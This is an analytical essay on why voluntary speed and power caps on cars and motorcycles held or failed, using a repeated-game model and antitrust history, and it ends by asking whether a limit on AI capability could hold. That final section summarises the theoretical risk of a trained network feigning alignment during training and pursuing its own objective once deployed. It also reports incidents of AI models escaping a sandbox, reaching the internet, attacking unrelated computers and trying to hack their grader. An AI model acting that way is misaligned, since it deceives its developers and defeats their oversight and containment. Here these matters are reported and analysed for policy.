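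If a law sets the limit, firms avoid most of these problems because they no longer need an agreement. They can also campaign for the law together. In its letter, the Commission did not object to carmakers preparing a common position on future legislation, provided they use it only to influence lawmakers and not to coordinate what they sell. American law generally protects joint lobbying too, despite the special restrictions in the 1969 decree. The large American trucking fleets did this in 2006, when they asked for a speed limiter rule. If the rule had been adopted, federal officials could have enforced the limit against owner-drivers who had never agreed to it.

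## Which conditions let a cap hold?

Rival firms can keep to a cap without a contract if each expects to lose more from the cap's collapse than it would gain by breaking it. Most of the voluntary caps on cars that have lasted withhold performance that few buyers want. Where buyers did want more, makers evaded the cap, sold exceptions to it or dropped it. Laws have restrained performance more firmly because they bind every seller, but governments can repeal them.

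### A model of the choice

A carmaker that breaks a cap gains customers at once but may lose the benefits of restraint for years. Game theorists model this as a repeated game, in which the same firms face the same choice in every period.

Let R be a firm's profit per period when all firms keep the cap, T its profit when it alone exceeds the cap, and P its profit when all have abandoned it. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. The weight d, between 0 and 1, is the value the firm puts on a pound of profit next period compared with a pound now. Suppose one breach ends the cap for good. A firm that always keeps the cap earns

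R + dR + d²R + … = R ÷ (1 − d)

A firm that breaks it earns T once and P in every later period:

T + dP ÷ (1 − d)

Keeping the cap pays at least as well when

d ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

A carmaker that breaks the cap gains T − R immediately and loses R − P in each later period. The threshold is the immediate gain divided by the sum of that gain and the loss in one later period. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has published the profits that carmakers expected from keeping or breaking a cap.

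| Situation | R | T | P | Lowest d at which the cap holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals see a breach at once | 10 | 14 | 8 | 0.67 |
| A breach stays hidden for three periods | 10 | 14 | 8 | 0.87 |
| Outsiders take some customers | 9 | 14 | 8 | 0.83 |
| Abandonment risks a law | 10 | 14 | 5 | 0.44 |

In the first row, a breach gains the firm 4 now and costs it 2 in every later period, so the threshold for d is 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. If the breach stays hidden for three periods, the firm earns 14 three times before its profit falls to 8. The condition then applies to d³ instead of d, which raises the threshold for d to the cube root of 0.67, or about 0.87.

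Outsiders weaken the cap here because they take customers only from firms that keep it, which lowers R but not T or P. If they took the same amount of business from every firm, whether or not it kept the cap, R, T and P would each fall by 1 and the threshold would stay at 0.67. An importer therefore threatens a cap only if it attracts buyers whom a firm could win back by breaking the cap.

The law in the last row has an expected cost of 3 per period, for example a 30 per cent chance of a rule that costs each firm 10. With this threat, a breach costs a firm 5 in every later period, so even a fairly impatient firm has reason to keep the cap. The threat works only if firms dislike the law. The large American trucking fleets asked for one, so threatening to pass it would not have restrained them.

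The value of d depends on how long rivals need to respond. A firm that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year has a d of 0.91 if rivals can respond within a year, which is above every threshold in the table. If they need five years to develop a matching engine, d falls to 0.62, and the basic cap fails, but the cap backed by the threat of a law still holds. Makers can change a speed limit in software much faster than they can develop an engine, so the first to exceed a speed cap would have less time to profit before rivals matched it.

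If the threat of a law disappeared, the threshold would rise from 0.44 to 0.67. The same firm, with a d of 0.62, would then break the cap even if its rivals and its own patience stayed the same.

The model relies on strong assumptions, namely that firms are identical, profits stay constant, everyone knows the figures, and a single breach ends the cap permanently. Real rivals often tolerate small breaches, as the German makers did when Audi sold a few cars with a higher limit. Milder punishment makes a breach more attractive, so d must be higher for a cap to hold. Even when d meets the threshold, the cap may fail, because firms that expect each other to abandon it will do so whatever the value of d.

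### Comparing the cases

| Cap | Whom it bound | Outsiders | What was measured | Ease of evasion | Cost to the firm | Threat of law | Penalty for a breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 280 PS | Japanese makers | Importers | Declared power | Easy | Rose as imports became more powerful | Faded | None | Ended in 2004 |
| Japan, 180 km/h | Japanese makers | Importers | Top speed | Fairly easy for owners | Very low | Faded | None | Still kept |
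| Japan, 64 PS (kei cars) | Kei makers | Very few | Declared power | Easy | Low | Possible loss of tax advantages | None | Still kept |
| Germany, 250 km/h | BMW, Mercedes, Audi | Porsche | Top speed | Easy, through tuners | Rose with engine power | Weak | None | Standard setting, with paid exceptions |
| Volvo, 180 km/h | Volvo alone | All rivals | Top speed | Few buyers have a reason to try | Low | Not needed | None | Still kept |
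| EU trucks, 90 km/h | All hauliers | Vans up to 3.5 tonnes | Limiter setting | Harder, but some tamper | Low, because rivals must comply too | Already law | Legal penalties | In force since 1994 |
| EU, intelligent speed assistance | All makers | None | Whether the vehicle responds to speeding | Drivers may switch it off | Low | Already law | No approval to sell | In force, but does not cap speed |
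| German diesel exhaust agreement | BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen | Other makers | Tank size and exhaust cleaning | Easy | Low, since small tanks saved space | Emission limits already applied | None, but fines for agreeing | Ended in 2014 |

None of the voluntary caps had a formal penalty, so penalties can't explain why some lasted and others didn't. Competition from importers outside the agreements doesn't explain it either. They sold faster and more powerful cars in Japan throughout, yet the Japanese makers dropped the 280 PS limit and kept the one on top speed. The choice of measure also fails to explain the difference, since the 280 PS agreement and the kei limit both used declared power, and only the kei limit survives.

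A cap's cost to the firm best matches whether the cap held. Japanese drivers have almost no use for speeds above 180 km/h, most kei buyers want a cheap family car, and Volvo's customers rarely choose a car for its top speed. In the model, this puts T barely above R. If T is no higher than R, a firm gains nothing by breaching the cap and will keep it without an agreement.

Explaining a cap's survival by saying that buyers didn't want more performance risks circular reasoning if the only evidence for this is that the cap survived. Some evidence of demand doesn't depend on whether the cap survived, such as the legal speed limit or the price buyers pay to raise a limiter. But this evidence can also mislead, since some Americans pay BMW for a top speed they can't legally use.

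A cap is also more likely to hold when its members share a benefit that they would lose together. Kei makers have a tax advantage to protect every year, whereas the 280 PS agreement came from worry about road deaths, and that worry faded as deaths fell. The threat of a law seems to better explain why firms adopt a cap than why they keep it.

Of the arrangements in the table, only the European truck limiter, which is required by law, has restrained firms that still have a reason to go faster.

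### Caps that survive only on paper

A cap can last because it restrains little. Its effect is the difference between the performance a maker sells and the performance it would have sold without the cap. By that measure, Dacia's limit has no effect on its slowest cars, while the German limit considerably lowered the top speed of BMW's later twelve-cylinder saloons.

Evasion can even help a cap survive. Suppose each Japanese maker sells an engine with 310 PS and declares 280. It keeps most of the customers it would have lost by selling a car that really had 280 PS, so its profit under the cap might be 12 instead of 10, which would lower the threshold from 0.67 to 0.33. A hidden breach endangers a cap when it takes customers from rivals who comply, but when every member evades to about the same degree, nobody loses much or has a reason to complain.

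Makers can also comply with a cap and still make a car quicker by improving something the cap doesn't measure, as they did with torque in the Skyline and the electric Sakura.

Europe's truck speed limiter has lasted and keeps trucks from going faster, but it depends on approved workshops, tamper protection and regular inspections, none of which the voluntary caps had.

If this account is right, a voluntary cap should fail when extra performance sells cars and members can easily evade the cap. It should last longer when few buyers want more performance, and a mandate should hold despite competition between sellers. Three more cases provide a rough check.

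### The American resolution of 1957

In February 1957 Harlow Curtice, the president of General Motors, proposed that American carmakers play down performance, according to Rotella's *GM's Infamous Racing Ban of 1963*, an enthusiast's history that draws on newspapers of the time. Curtice hoped to avoid federal limits. Racing had become a political risk after a crash at Le Mans in 1955 killed about 80 people, most of them spectators. It was also expensive, which *Time* gave as the carmakers' reason for giving it up.

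On 6 June, members of the Automobile Manufacturers Association voted unanimously to play down speed and horsepower in advertising and to cut every link with racing, including the supply of a pace car for the Indianapolis 500. Sports Illustrated's *Events & Discoveries* (1957) quotes an executive who said the members had repeatedly reworded the resolution so that nobody would call it collusion, but the magazine still did.

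The resolution limited racing and publicity, not engines, and the makers hoped this would satisfy critics of performance. Horsepower and engine size kept rising into the early 1960s, according to an EBSCO reference article on the period.

At first the makers did withdraw. SPEED SPORT's *NASCAR In 1957* (2023) quotes John Holman of the Ford team as saying that he was closing the shop and that the drivers now had the cars. But Sports Illustrated's *Scorecard* (1962) reported that Holman and a partner, Ralph Moody, had long been running an unofficial Ford team. Pontiac, Chevrolet and Plymouth had similar arrangements. In Sports Illustrated's *Someone Up There Said 'Let's Race,' and Lo Ford Came Flying* (1967), a Ford official described the factories as having worked "out of seemingly abandoned warehouses on the outskirts of town".

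Makers also offered racing parts as "optional equipment", which in theory any customer could buy. Ford found another way round in 1961, when it bought the spark-plug maker Autolite and its $2 million racing programme. Rotella reports that Henry Ford II, who became president of the association that June, considered the programme exempt because Autolite was a supplier and had started it before the purchase.

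None of this was very secret. SPEED SPORT's *NASCAR In 1962* (2023) records that Paul Rogers, a member of Congress, complained in April 1962 of growing signs that the makers were breaking their promise. So the hidden breach in the model doesn't quite match what happened. The makers tolerated each other's evasion until it stopped being equal. By the summer of 1962, Pontiac and Chevrolet were winning most of the races, and Ford was officially keeping to a rule that its rivals evaded more successfully.

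Ford withdrew from the resolution in June. Henry Ford II said that some car divisions, "including our own", had interpreted it more and more freely. Chrysler withdrew immediately afterward. General Motors stayed, and one of its employees told Sports Illustrated that Ford was crazy to start this again. General Motors had let its own divisions evade the resolution, so it had more to lose from open competition than from keeping the existing arrangement.

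American Motors defended its decision to keep to the resolution. According to Rotella, newspapers of the time hinted that its head, Roy Abernethy, resented losing sales to rivals that raced, although the company was having a very good year. In a speech on 18 January 1963, Abernethy criticised the other carmakers and warned that their advertising would bring unwanted attention from the government.

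Within a week General Motors was enforcing the old resolution on itself. On 24 January Pontiac announced the end of its Super Duty racing engines, and one of its engineers later told Rotella that anyone who broke the new policy would lose their job. Enthusiasts usually attribute this to the company's fear that antitrust officials would break it up, but Rotella thinks the complaints about racing mattered at least as much. Whatever its motive, General Motors could dismiss its own staff, while the association had no comparable power over its members. Pontiac's engineers then applied what they had learned from racing to a fast road car, the GTO.

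NASCAR, which ran the main stock-car championship, could refuse entry to cars that broke its rules, a power the carmakers' association lacked. A week after Ford withdrew, NASCAR's head, Bill France, announced that from 1963 engines could not exceed 7 litres. Like the 280 PS limit, this limit was close to the existing maximum, at about the size of the largest engine already in use.

The resolution lasted only five years because winning races sold cars, evasion was easy and no member faced a penalty, which fits the model. Congress promised to investigate the withdrawals but never limited engine power, so the threat behind the original agreement was weaker than the makers had feared.

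### The motorcycle makers' 300 km/h limit

Motorcycle makers agreed to limit top speeds after Suzuki's Hayabusa reached more than 310 km/h in 1999. *Speed Bleed* (Edwards, 2000) describes a promotional video in which a Hayabusa passes between two cars travelling at 250 km/h on the autobahn. The video angered European politicians, particularly in Germany and France. In October, BMW officials travelled to Japan, warned of legislation and proposed a voluntary limit of 300 km/h. At the time, BMW made only one motorcycle with 100 horsepower, so the limit would barely restrict it.

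Japanese and European motorcycle makers met in Bologna in December and agreed to "freeze and reduce" top speeds and to stop using them to compete in marketing. By 2001 no standard motorcycle was to exceed 299 km/h. The makers also promised to consider a further reduction, to a suggested 250 km/h, but never made that reduction.

Motorcycle makers had some reason to take the threat of a law seriously. Neligan reports that the European Commission began a three-year campaign in 1995 to ban high-performance motorcycles. The campaign failed after a Dutch study did not support a power limit. In the United States, Senator John Danforth had introduced a bill against very fast motorcycles in 1987. Burns (2012), in *Fifty Years of "Do You Have Any Idea How Fast You Were Going?"*, writes that the bill alarmed makers until it died, and that they then began competing harder. The top speed of the fastest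 Kawasaki rose from 159 mph in 1986 to 176 mph (283 km/h) in 1990.

Kawasaki had the most to lose from the agreement, because it was about to launch the ZX-12R. According to leaks, the motorcycle had reached 197 mph (317 km/h) in testing. Kawasaki cancelled the press launch and fitted altered engine control units. Hoyer (2000), in *ZX-12R*, measured 187 mph, with 700 rpm still unused in top gear. The 2000 Hayabusa, made by Kawasaki's main rival, Suzuki, reached 191 mph in the same magazine's test, so Kawasaki had apparently complied before Suzuki applied the limit to its American models.

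The agreement then held fairly well for most of a decade. The Los Angeles Times article *Suzuki Hayabusa is about speed, and then some* reports that an electronic limiter kept the 2008 Hayabusa to 186 mph (299 km/h) despite its 194 horsepower. Sales had grown strongly in the meantime. Burns suspects easy credit was responsible, but the limit evidently didn't put many buyers off.

The first open challenge came in 2007, when MV Agusta, a small Italian maker that had not joined the agreement, advertised a motorcycle that could supposedly reach 312 km/h. In 2010, Burns's magazine measured a BMW at 188 mph (303 km/h). The excess of 3 or 4 km/h could have come from the wind or the test equipment, but BMW, which had proposed the limit, now advertises a motorcycle that exceeds it. BMW Group's *The new BMW M 1000 RR* says that better aerodynamics raised the top speed from 306 to 314 km/h.

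Jalopnik's *The History Of The Gentlemen's Agreement That Capped Motorcycle Speed* describes digital speedometers that still reflect the agreement, stopping at 299 km/h and showing only dashes while the motorcycle keeps accelerating. It attributes the limit's decline to the fading threat of regulation. This explanation fits the model, although no maker has given it as a reason.

The limit also outlasted the American resolution partly because the makers sacrificed little by complying. Kawasaki gave up about 16 km/h that almost no owner could use on a public road, and riders who wanted it back could go to a tuner. The makers could still compete on acceleration, handling and power.

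### France's 100-horsepower motorcycle limit

In France, a 1984 decree limited motorcycles to 100 horsepower (73.6 kW), according to Suguenot's *Question écrite n° 94906*, a parliamentary question with the government's reply. (Visordown's *French 100bhp limit to be revoked* dates the limit to 1985.) From 1995, an exception in European law let France refuse to register more powerful motorcycles. The limit applied to every maker, so Japanese and Italian firms sold restricted versions in France of motorcycles that had full power elsewhere.

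Some owners restored the missing power. Insurers refused to pay for accidents involving these motorcycles, and the government defended the insurers because the owners had broken the law on engine power. Losing coverage could ruin a rider who injured someone, a much heavier penalty than any voluntary cap carried. There is no known count of how many owners restored the power.

The limit reduced top speed less than its supporters may have hoped. By the cube rule, a motorcycle that reaches 290 km/h with 180 horsepower would still reach about 238 km/h with 100, if its gearing allowed. That is more than 100 km/h above the French motorway limit. Restricting power reduced acceleration more noticeably, which may matter for safety, but the evidence on crashes was thin and contradictory. Many studies had recorded engine size instead of power. Visordown states that research proved the limit had no effect,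 but such evidence can't establish that.

The French power limit was the only one in the EU, and the European Commission wanted the same rules across the single market. Competition between makers did not end the limit. The European Commission's *Regulation on two- or three-wheel vehicles and quadricycles* (2010) assessed it alongside advanced brakes and measures against tampering. In 2012 the French government was still defending the limit and said that some other member states were considering their own.

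The resulting EU regulation applied from 1 January 2016. It stopped member states from limiting the power of new motorcycles and required anti-lock brakes on the more powerful ones. France carried this out with a decree published on 14 April, as the government explained in its reply to Vergnier (*Question écrite n° 94381*). The decree also let owners of older motorcycles restore full power if they had anti-lock brakes and met earlier European approval rules.

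France replaced the limit with other restrictions. The Automobile Club's *La fin du bridage à 100 CV et de l'accès direct* describes a decree of 31 May 2016 that required riders to gain experience before riding the most powerful motorcycles. Speed cameras also received more attention. In its recommendations on power and speed, the National Road Safety Council's *Safety of powered two-wheelers* (2021) called for automatic enforcement to work as well for motorcycles as for cars, and for larger characters on motorcycle number plates.

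The French limit lasted about 30 years without clear evidence that it saved lives, so a mandate does not need proven benefits to last. It survived competition because every seller in France had to follow it, but a higher authority could still overrule France. The American truck proposal met a similar obstacle because it conflicted with speed limits that the states had chosen.

### What research on self-regulation adds

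Economists have studied pre-emption mainly through pollution. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett started from the fact that people who want a law must spend time and money to get it. Firms can prevent the campaign by restraining themselves enough that it is no longer worth the effort.

For example, suppose a law would be worth 10 to its supporters and a campaign for it would cost them 6. They will campaign, because they would gain 4 overall. If the industry voluntarily adopts restraint worth 5 to them, the law would add only another 5, which is less than the campaign would cost. Restraint worth slightly more than 4 would be enough to prevent the campaign. Voluntary restraint will therefore usually be weaker than the law it prevents, but both sides can still be better off because neither has to pay for a political fight.

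Maxwell and his co-authors tested part of this with American data on toxic chemical releases. Releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, as we would expect if firms respond to the threat of regulation. The test supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because these states may differ in other ways that also reduce pollution.

The theory does not fit the speed caps well. The German limiter gave campaigners almost nothing they wanted. If it helped the makers at all, it probably did so by denying those campaigners a shocking example. The Hayabusa video provided one, which may be why the motorcycle makers agreed to stop advertising speed as well as to limit it.

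When an industry limits itself to pre-empt regulation, each firm also has a reason to leave the restraint to others, as Porsche did in Germany. In a 2008 paper on voluntary agreements, Na Li Dawson and Kathleen Segerson showed that if the whole industry would otherwise face a tax, some firms may still find it worthwhile to restrain themselves even when others don't. An agreement can therefore hold without every firm, but its members bear a burden that outsiders avoid.

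Andrew King and Michael Lenox were more sceptical in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, also from 2000. They examined Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry began after the 1984 Bhopal disaster damaged its reputation. Members promised to follow safety and environmental codes, but at the time no outside body checked them and the association did not expel those that did not comply. King and Lenox found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. Firms with worse records were also more likely to join, perhaps because membership improved their image.

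Later work confirmed the result on pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a separate study, however, they found that membership reduced accidents considerably. Firms gain directly from preventing accidents, which can destroy a plant and injure its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Hauliers also gain directly from saving fuel, which may explain why they limit their own trucks without an agreement.

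A 2010 study by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel looked at American factories that had promised to police their own compliance with air pollution law. Factories were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, but less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. Companies under threat can evidently make a promise without trying very hard to keep it, as the carmakers seem to have done with their 1957 resolution.

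These studies concern pollution, which customers rarely notice when they buy a product. Carmakers are probably more tempted to exceed a cap than chemical firms were, because buyers notice speed and power.

### A small and selected sample

Eleven cases are too few to separate the effects of the seven conditions in the table. Even if each condition were either present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations. Several explanations can fit the eleven outcomes, and the emphasis on low cost reflects a judgement that it fits them with the fewest exceptions.

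The cases are also not independent. BMW took part in the autobahn limit, the diesel exhaust agreement and the motorcycle limit. The same Japanese makers adopted the 180 km/h and 280 PS limits, and some of them also make kei cars and motorcycles. These makers may have kept several caps because of habits or relationships that firms elsewhere lack.

These cases are also not a random selection. Enthusiasts have recorded limits on famous fast cars in great detail, while a failed agreement on a less popular subject may have left no trace. The diesel exhaust agreement became public only because Daimler reported it. Voluntary caps are more fragile than these cases suggest if most of the missing agreements collapsed early, and more durable if many are still working unnoticed.

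A better study would start from the records of trade associations and competition authorities, and include proposals that firms rejected. Researchers would then estimate how much buyers would pay for the withheld performance before checking whether each cap survived. No known study of vehicle limits has done this.

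## Could a limit on AI capability meet the same conditions?

A voluntary limit on AI capability would meet few of the conditions that helped vehicle caps last. Customers pay for extra capability, developers have no agreed way to measure it, and the best freely downloadable models are only about three months behind the leaders. Developers can more easily hold back skills that few customers want, such as hacking. A limit on the pace of development would probably need a law, and an American law can't bind developers in China.

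### What a limit could apply to

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of stored numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training material. A government could cap the computation they use for this. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is already presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as risk assessment, but the Act does not forbid larger models.

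A compute cap would resemble the displacement rule for kei cars. Inspectors could check it without testing performance, but developers would learn to get more from the same allowance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, developers working within a fixed allowance could after two years match performance that would have taken eight times as much computation at the start. The paper's range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time implies a multiple of about 3 to 28.

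A cap could instead limit a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks, or how fast developers build stronger models. It could also bar models from using search or planning internally.

| Limit on | Nearest vehicle counterpart | How a developer could comply and still gain capability |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Engine displacement of kei cars | Better training methods, or more computation each time the model answers |
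| A dangerous skill | Top speed | Improve general skills that carry over, such as programming |
| Pace of development | The motorcycle makers' promise to freeze top speeds | Continue research that the limit does not cover |
| Internal search or planning | A ban on one type of engine | Have the model write out its plans, or add separate search software |

### Why anyone would rule out internal planning

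The concern comes mainly from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser, because it searches for weights that make the network score well. The trained network may not be one, because it may be only a large collection of rules of thumb.

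A network that searches for a good action can do better on a varied task than one with memorised responses, so training may produce a network that searches. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Developers train the network by rewarding its behaviour, without directly checking its objective, so its objective may differ from the one they intended.

Suppose developers train a network to escape from mazes, and every exit in training has a green sign above it. A network that plans routes to exits and one that plans routes to green signs will get the same score. If someone then moves the sign away from the exit, the second network will plan an efficient route to the sign. A network with only rules of thumb might also fail, but it would be less capable of pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar surroundings.

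The worst case in the paper is a network that understands it is in training. It could behave as its developers want so that they don't change its objective, then pursue that objective once deployed. The argument is theoretical, with no experiments. The paper suggests ways to reduce the risk, including limiting the network's memory and computing time, and writing the search procedure by hand so that training is less likely to produce its own.

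A ban on networks that can search or plan is attractive because a network that can do neither could not become a mesa-optimiser. But the ban would also cover ordinary products. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose possible rhyming words before it wrote the line that would end in one of them. When the researchers suppressed its planned word, "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This is planning on a very small scale, but a strict ban would have to make an exception for it or prohibit a chatbot released in 2024.

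Developers also sell agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer, and planning is much of what customers pay for. If only one company gave up planning, it would lose those customers to its rivals. A regulator would also have trouble enforcing a ban, since nobody can yet prove that a large network does no internal planning. A more practical rule might require models to plan in written steps that people or software can monitor. That would keep most of the commercial value, but the monitoring would work only if the written steps reflected the model's real reasoning.

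### What developers have already held back

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made.

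The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, and if the failed tasks were the hardest attacks, the removal may matter more than the scores suggest. But the model Moonshot released is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Hacking relies heavily on programming, which Moonshot had good reason to improve. Carmakers similarly left top speed unchanged and kept improving acceleration.

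OpenAI has held back its own training more than once. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it said it slowed development in August 2026 because of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyberattack capability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the slowdown followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, an isolated testing environment.

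A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It then argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That November, it described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

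These pauses show that a leading developer can stop briefly without waiting for its rivals. They are weaker evidence that it could stop for long, since the second lasted 11 days and OpenAI alone decided when to resume. The first pause may also have cost OpenAI less because computing power was scarce, and chips that are not training a model can often serve customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that OpenAI had temporarily closed its $200-a-month plan to new subscribers to save capacity.

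Some AI companies have safety rules that depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a similar clause in a footnote. A revision in February 2026 went further by separating what Anthropic would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Companies revise these documents often, so older clauses may no longer apply.

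Such a clause makes a limit easier to adopt, because a company doesn't have to keep it while losing customers to competitors that don't. But it also means one careless developer could lead several companies to loosen their rules at once. Japanese carmakers seem to have treated the 280 PS limit the same way.

### Proposals for a shared limit

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

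Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He worried that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet.

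His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law in November that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

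OpenAI has suggested limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate at each successive threshold. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not decided where to set the threshold or how a developer would pass.

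The White House preferred self-regulation. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Trump called it morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord set no ceiling on capability or pace.

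British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement on 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The outline has no capability ceiling either, though disclosure and independent checks would make a later ceiling easier to enforce.

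Critics suspect that the leading developers want protection from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means companies shaping the rules that govern them to their own advantage (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, December 2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

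The large American trucking fleets had a similar interest in a speed limiter that would slow owner-drivers more than themselves. But not every part of Amodei's plan favours Anthropic in that way. A wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one would mainly affect frontier companies, including Anthropic. Audits and risk assessments fit the charge better, because a small company has less revenue to cover their cost and Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

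Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Anthropic from the other side. Amodei argues that a successful, careful company can start a "race to the top", for instance because job applicants tell its rivals which safety practices attracted them. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low to justify speeding it up.

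### May developers lawfully agree to slow down?

Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, arguing that an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions worth less. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements between competitors. They seek three times their losses and an order for the companies to stop.

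The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public. Amodei had written that some safety discussions between companies would need a "narrow waiver" from the government. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew about the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

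Openness did not protect BMW in the diesel exhaust case, and it may not protect the AI developers. But the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and several executives can endorse an essay without agreeing to any particular limit. OpenAI also had its own reasons to pause after security incidents. The plaintiffs will also find it hard to show how much better a subscription would have been without the alleged pact.

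The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for broad protection. An exemption looks unlikely. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an exemption and new regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley has refused to support an exemption.

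Most of the competition experts in *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) opposed an exemption too, although many wanted official guidance. Several suggested that the Justice Department review specific plans in advance through business review letters. One objected to any test that weighs safety against lost competition, because the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the engineering society may forbid it. The opinions are few, hand-picked and published by a business lobby, but the experts have different political views.

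Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more freedom to work together on safety than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse but propose a structure for safety talks.

The form of the agreement probably matters most. Developers could agree not to continue a risky training run without documented safeguards, and leave each company free to meet that standard as quickly as it can. Both European and American law can accommodate a shared safety minimum of this kind. An agreement not to train a stronger model before a certain date would directly restrict technical development, much like the diesel agreement, and developers would find it very hard to defend in Europe without a law behind it.

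The White House accord does not solve the problem. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly and set standards, but encouragement from officials did not protect the American carmakers in 1969. The Defense Production Act would protect developers only if an administration sponsored their agreement, and the present administration has described the companies' request as moat-digging.

### Outsiders about three months behind

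Companies outside an agreement would be a bigger problem for AI than importers were for Japan's carmakers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models, going by public releases. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Developers also have stronger models that they haven't released, and the gap between those may be different.

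The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would use up two-thirds to nearly all of a three-month lead if it delayed the American developers by its full length and Moonshot kept its pace. Two such waits a year would total 120 to 180 days, more than the whole lead. The loss would be smaller if developers used the wait for testing they had to do anyway. Moonshot might also slow down if it learns partly from the leaders' methods and products.

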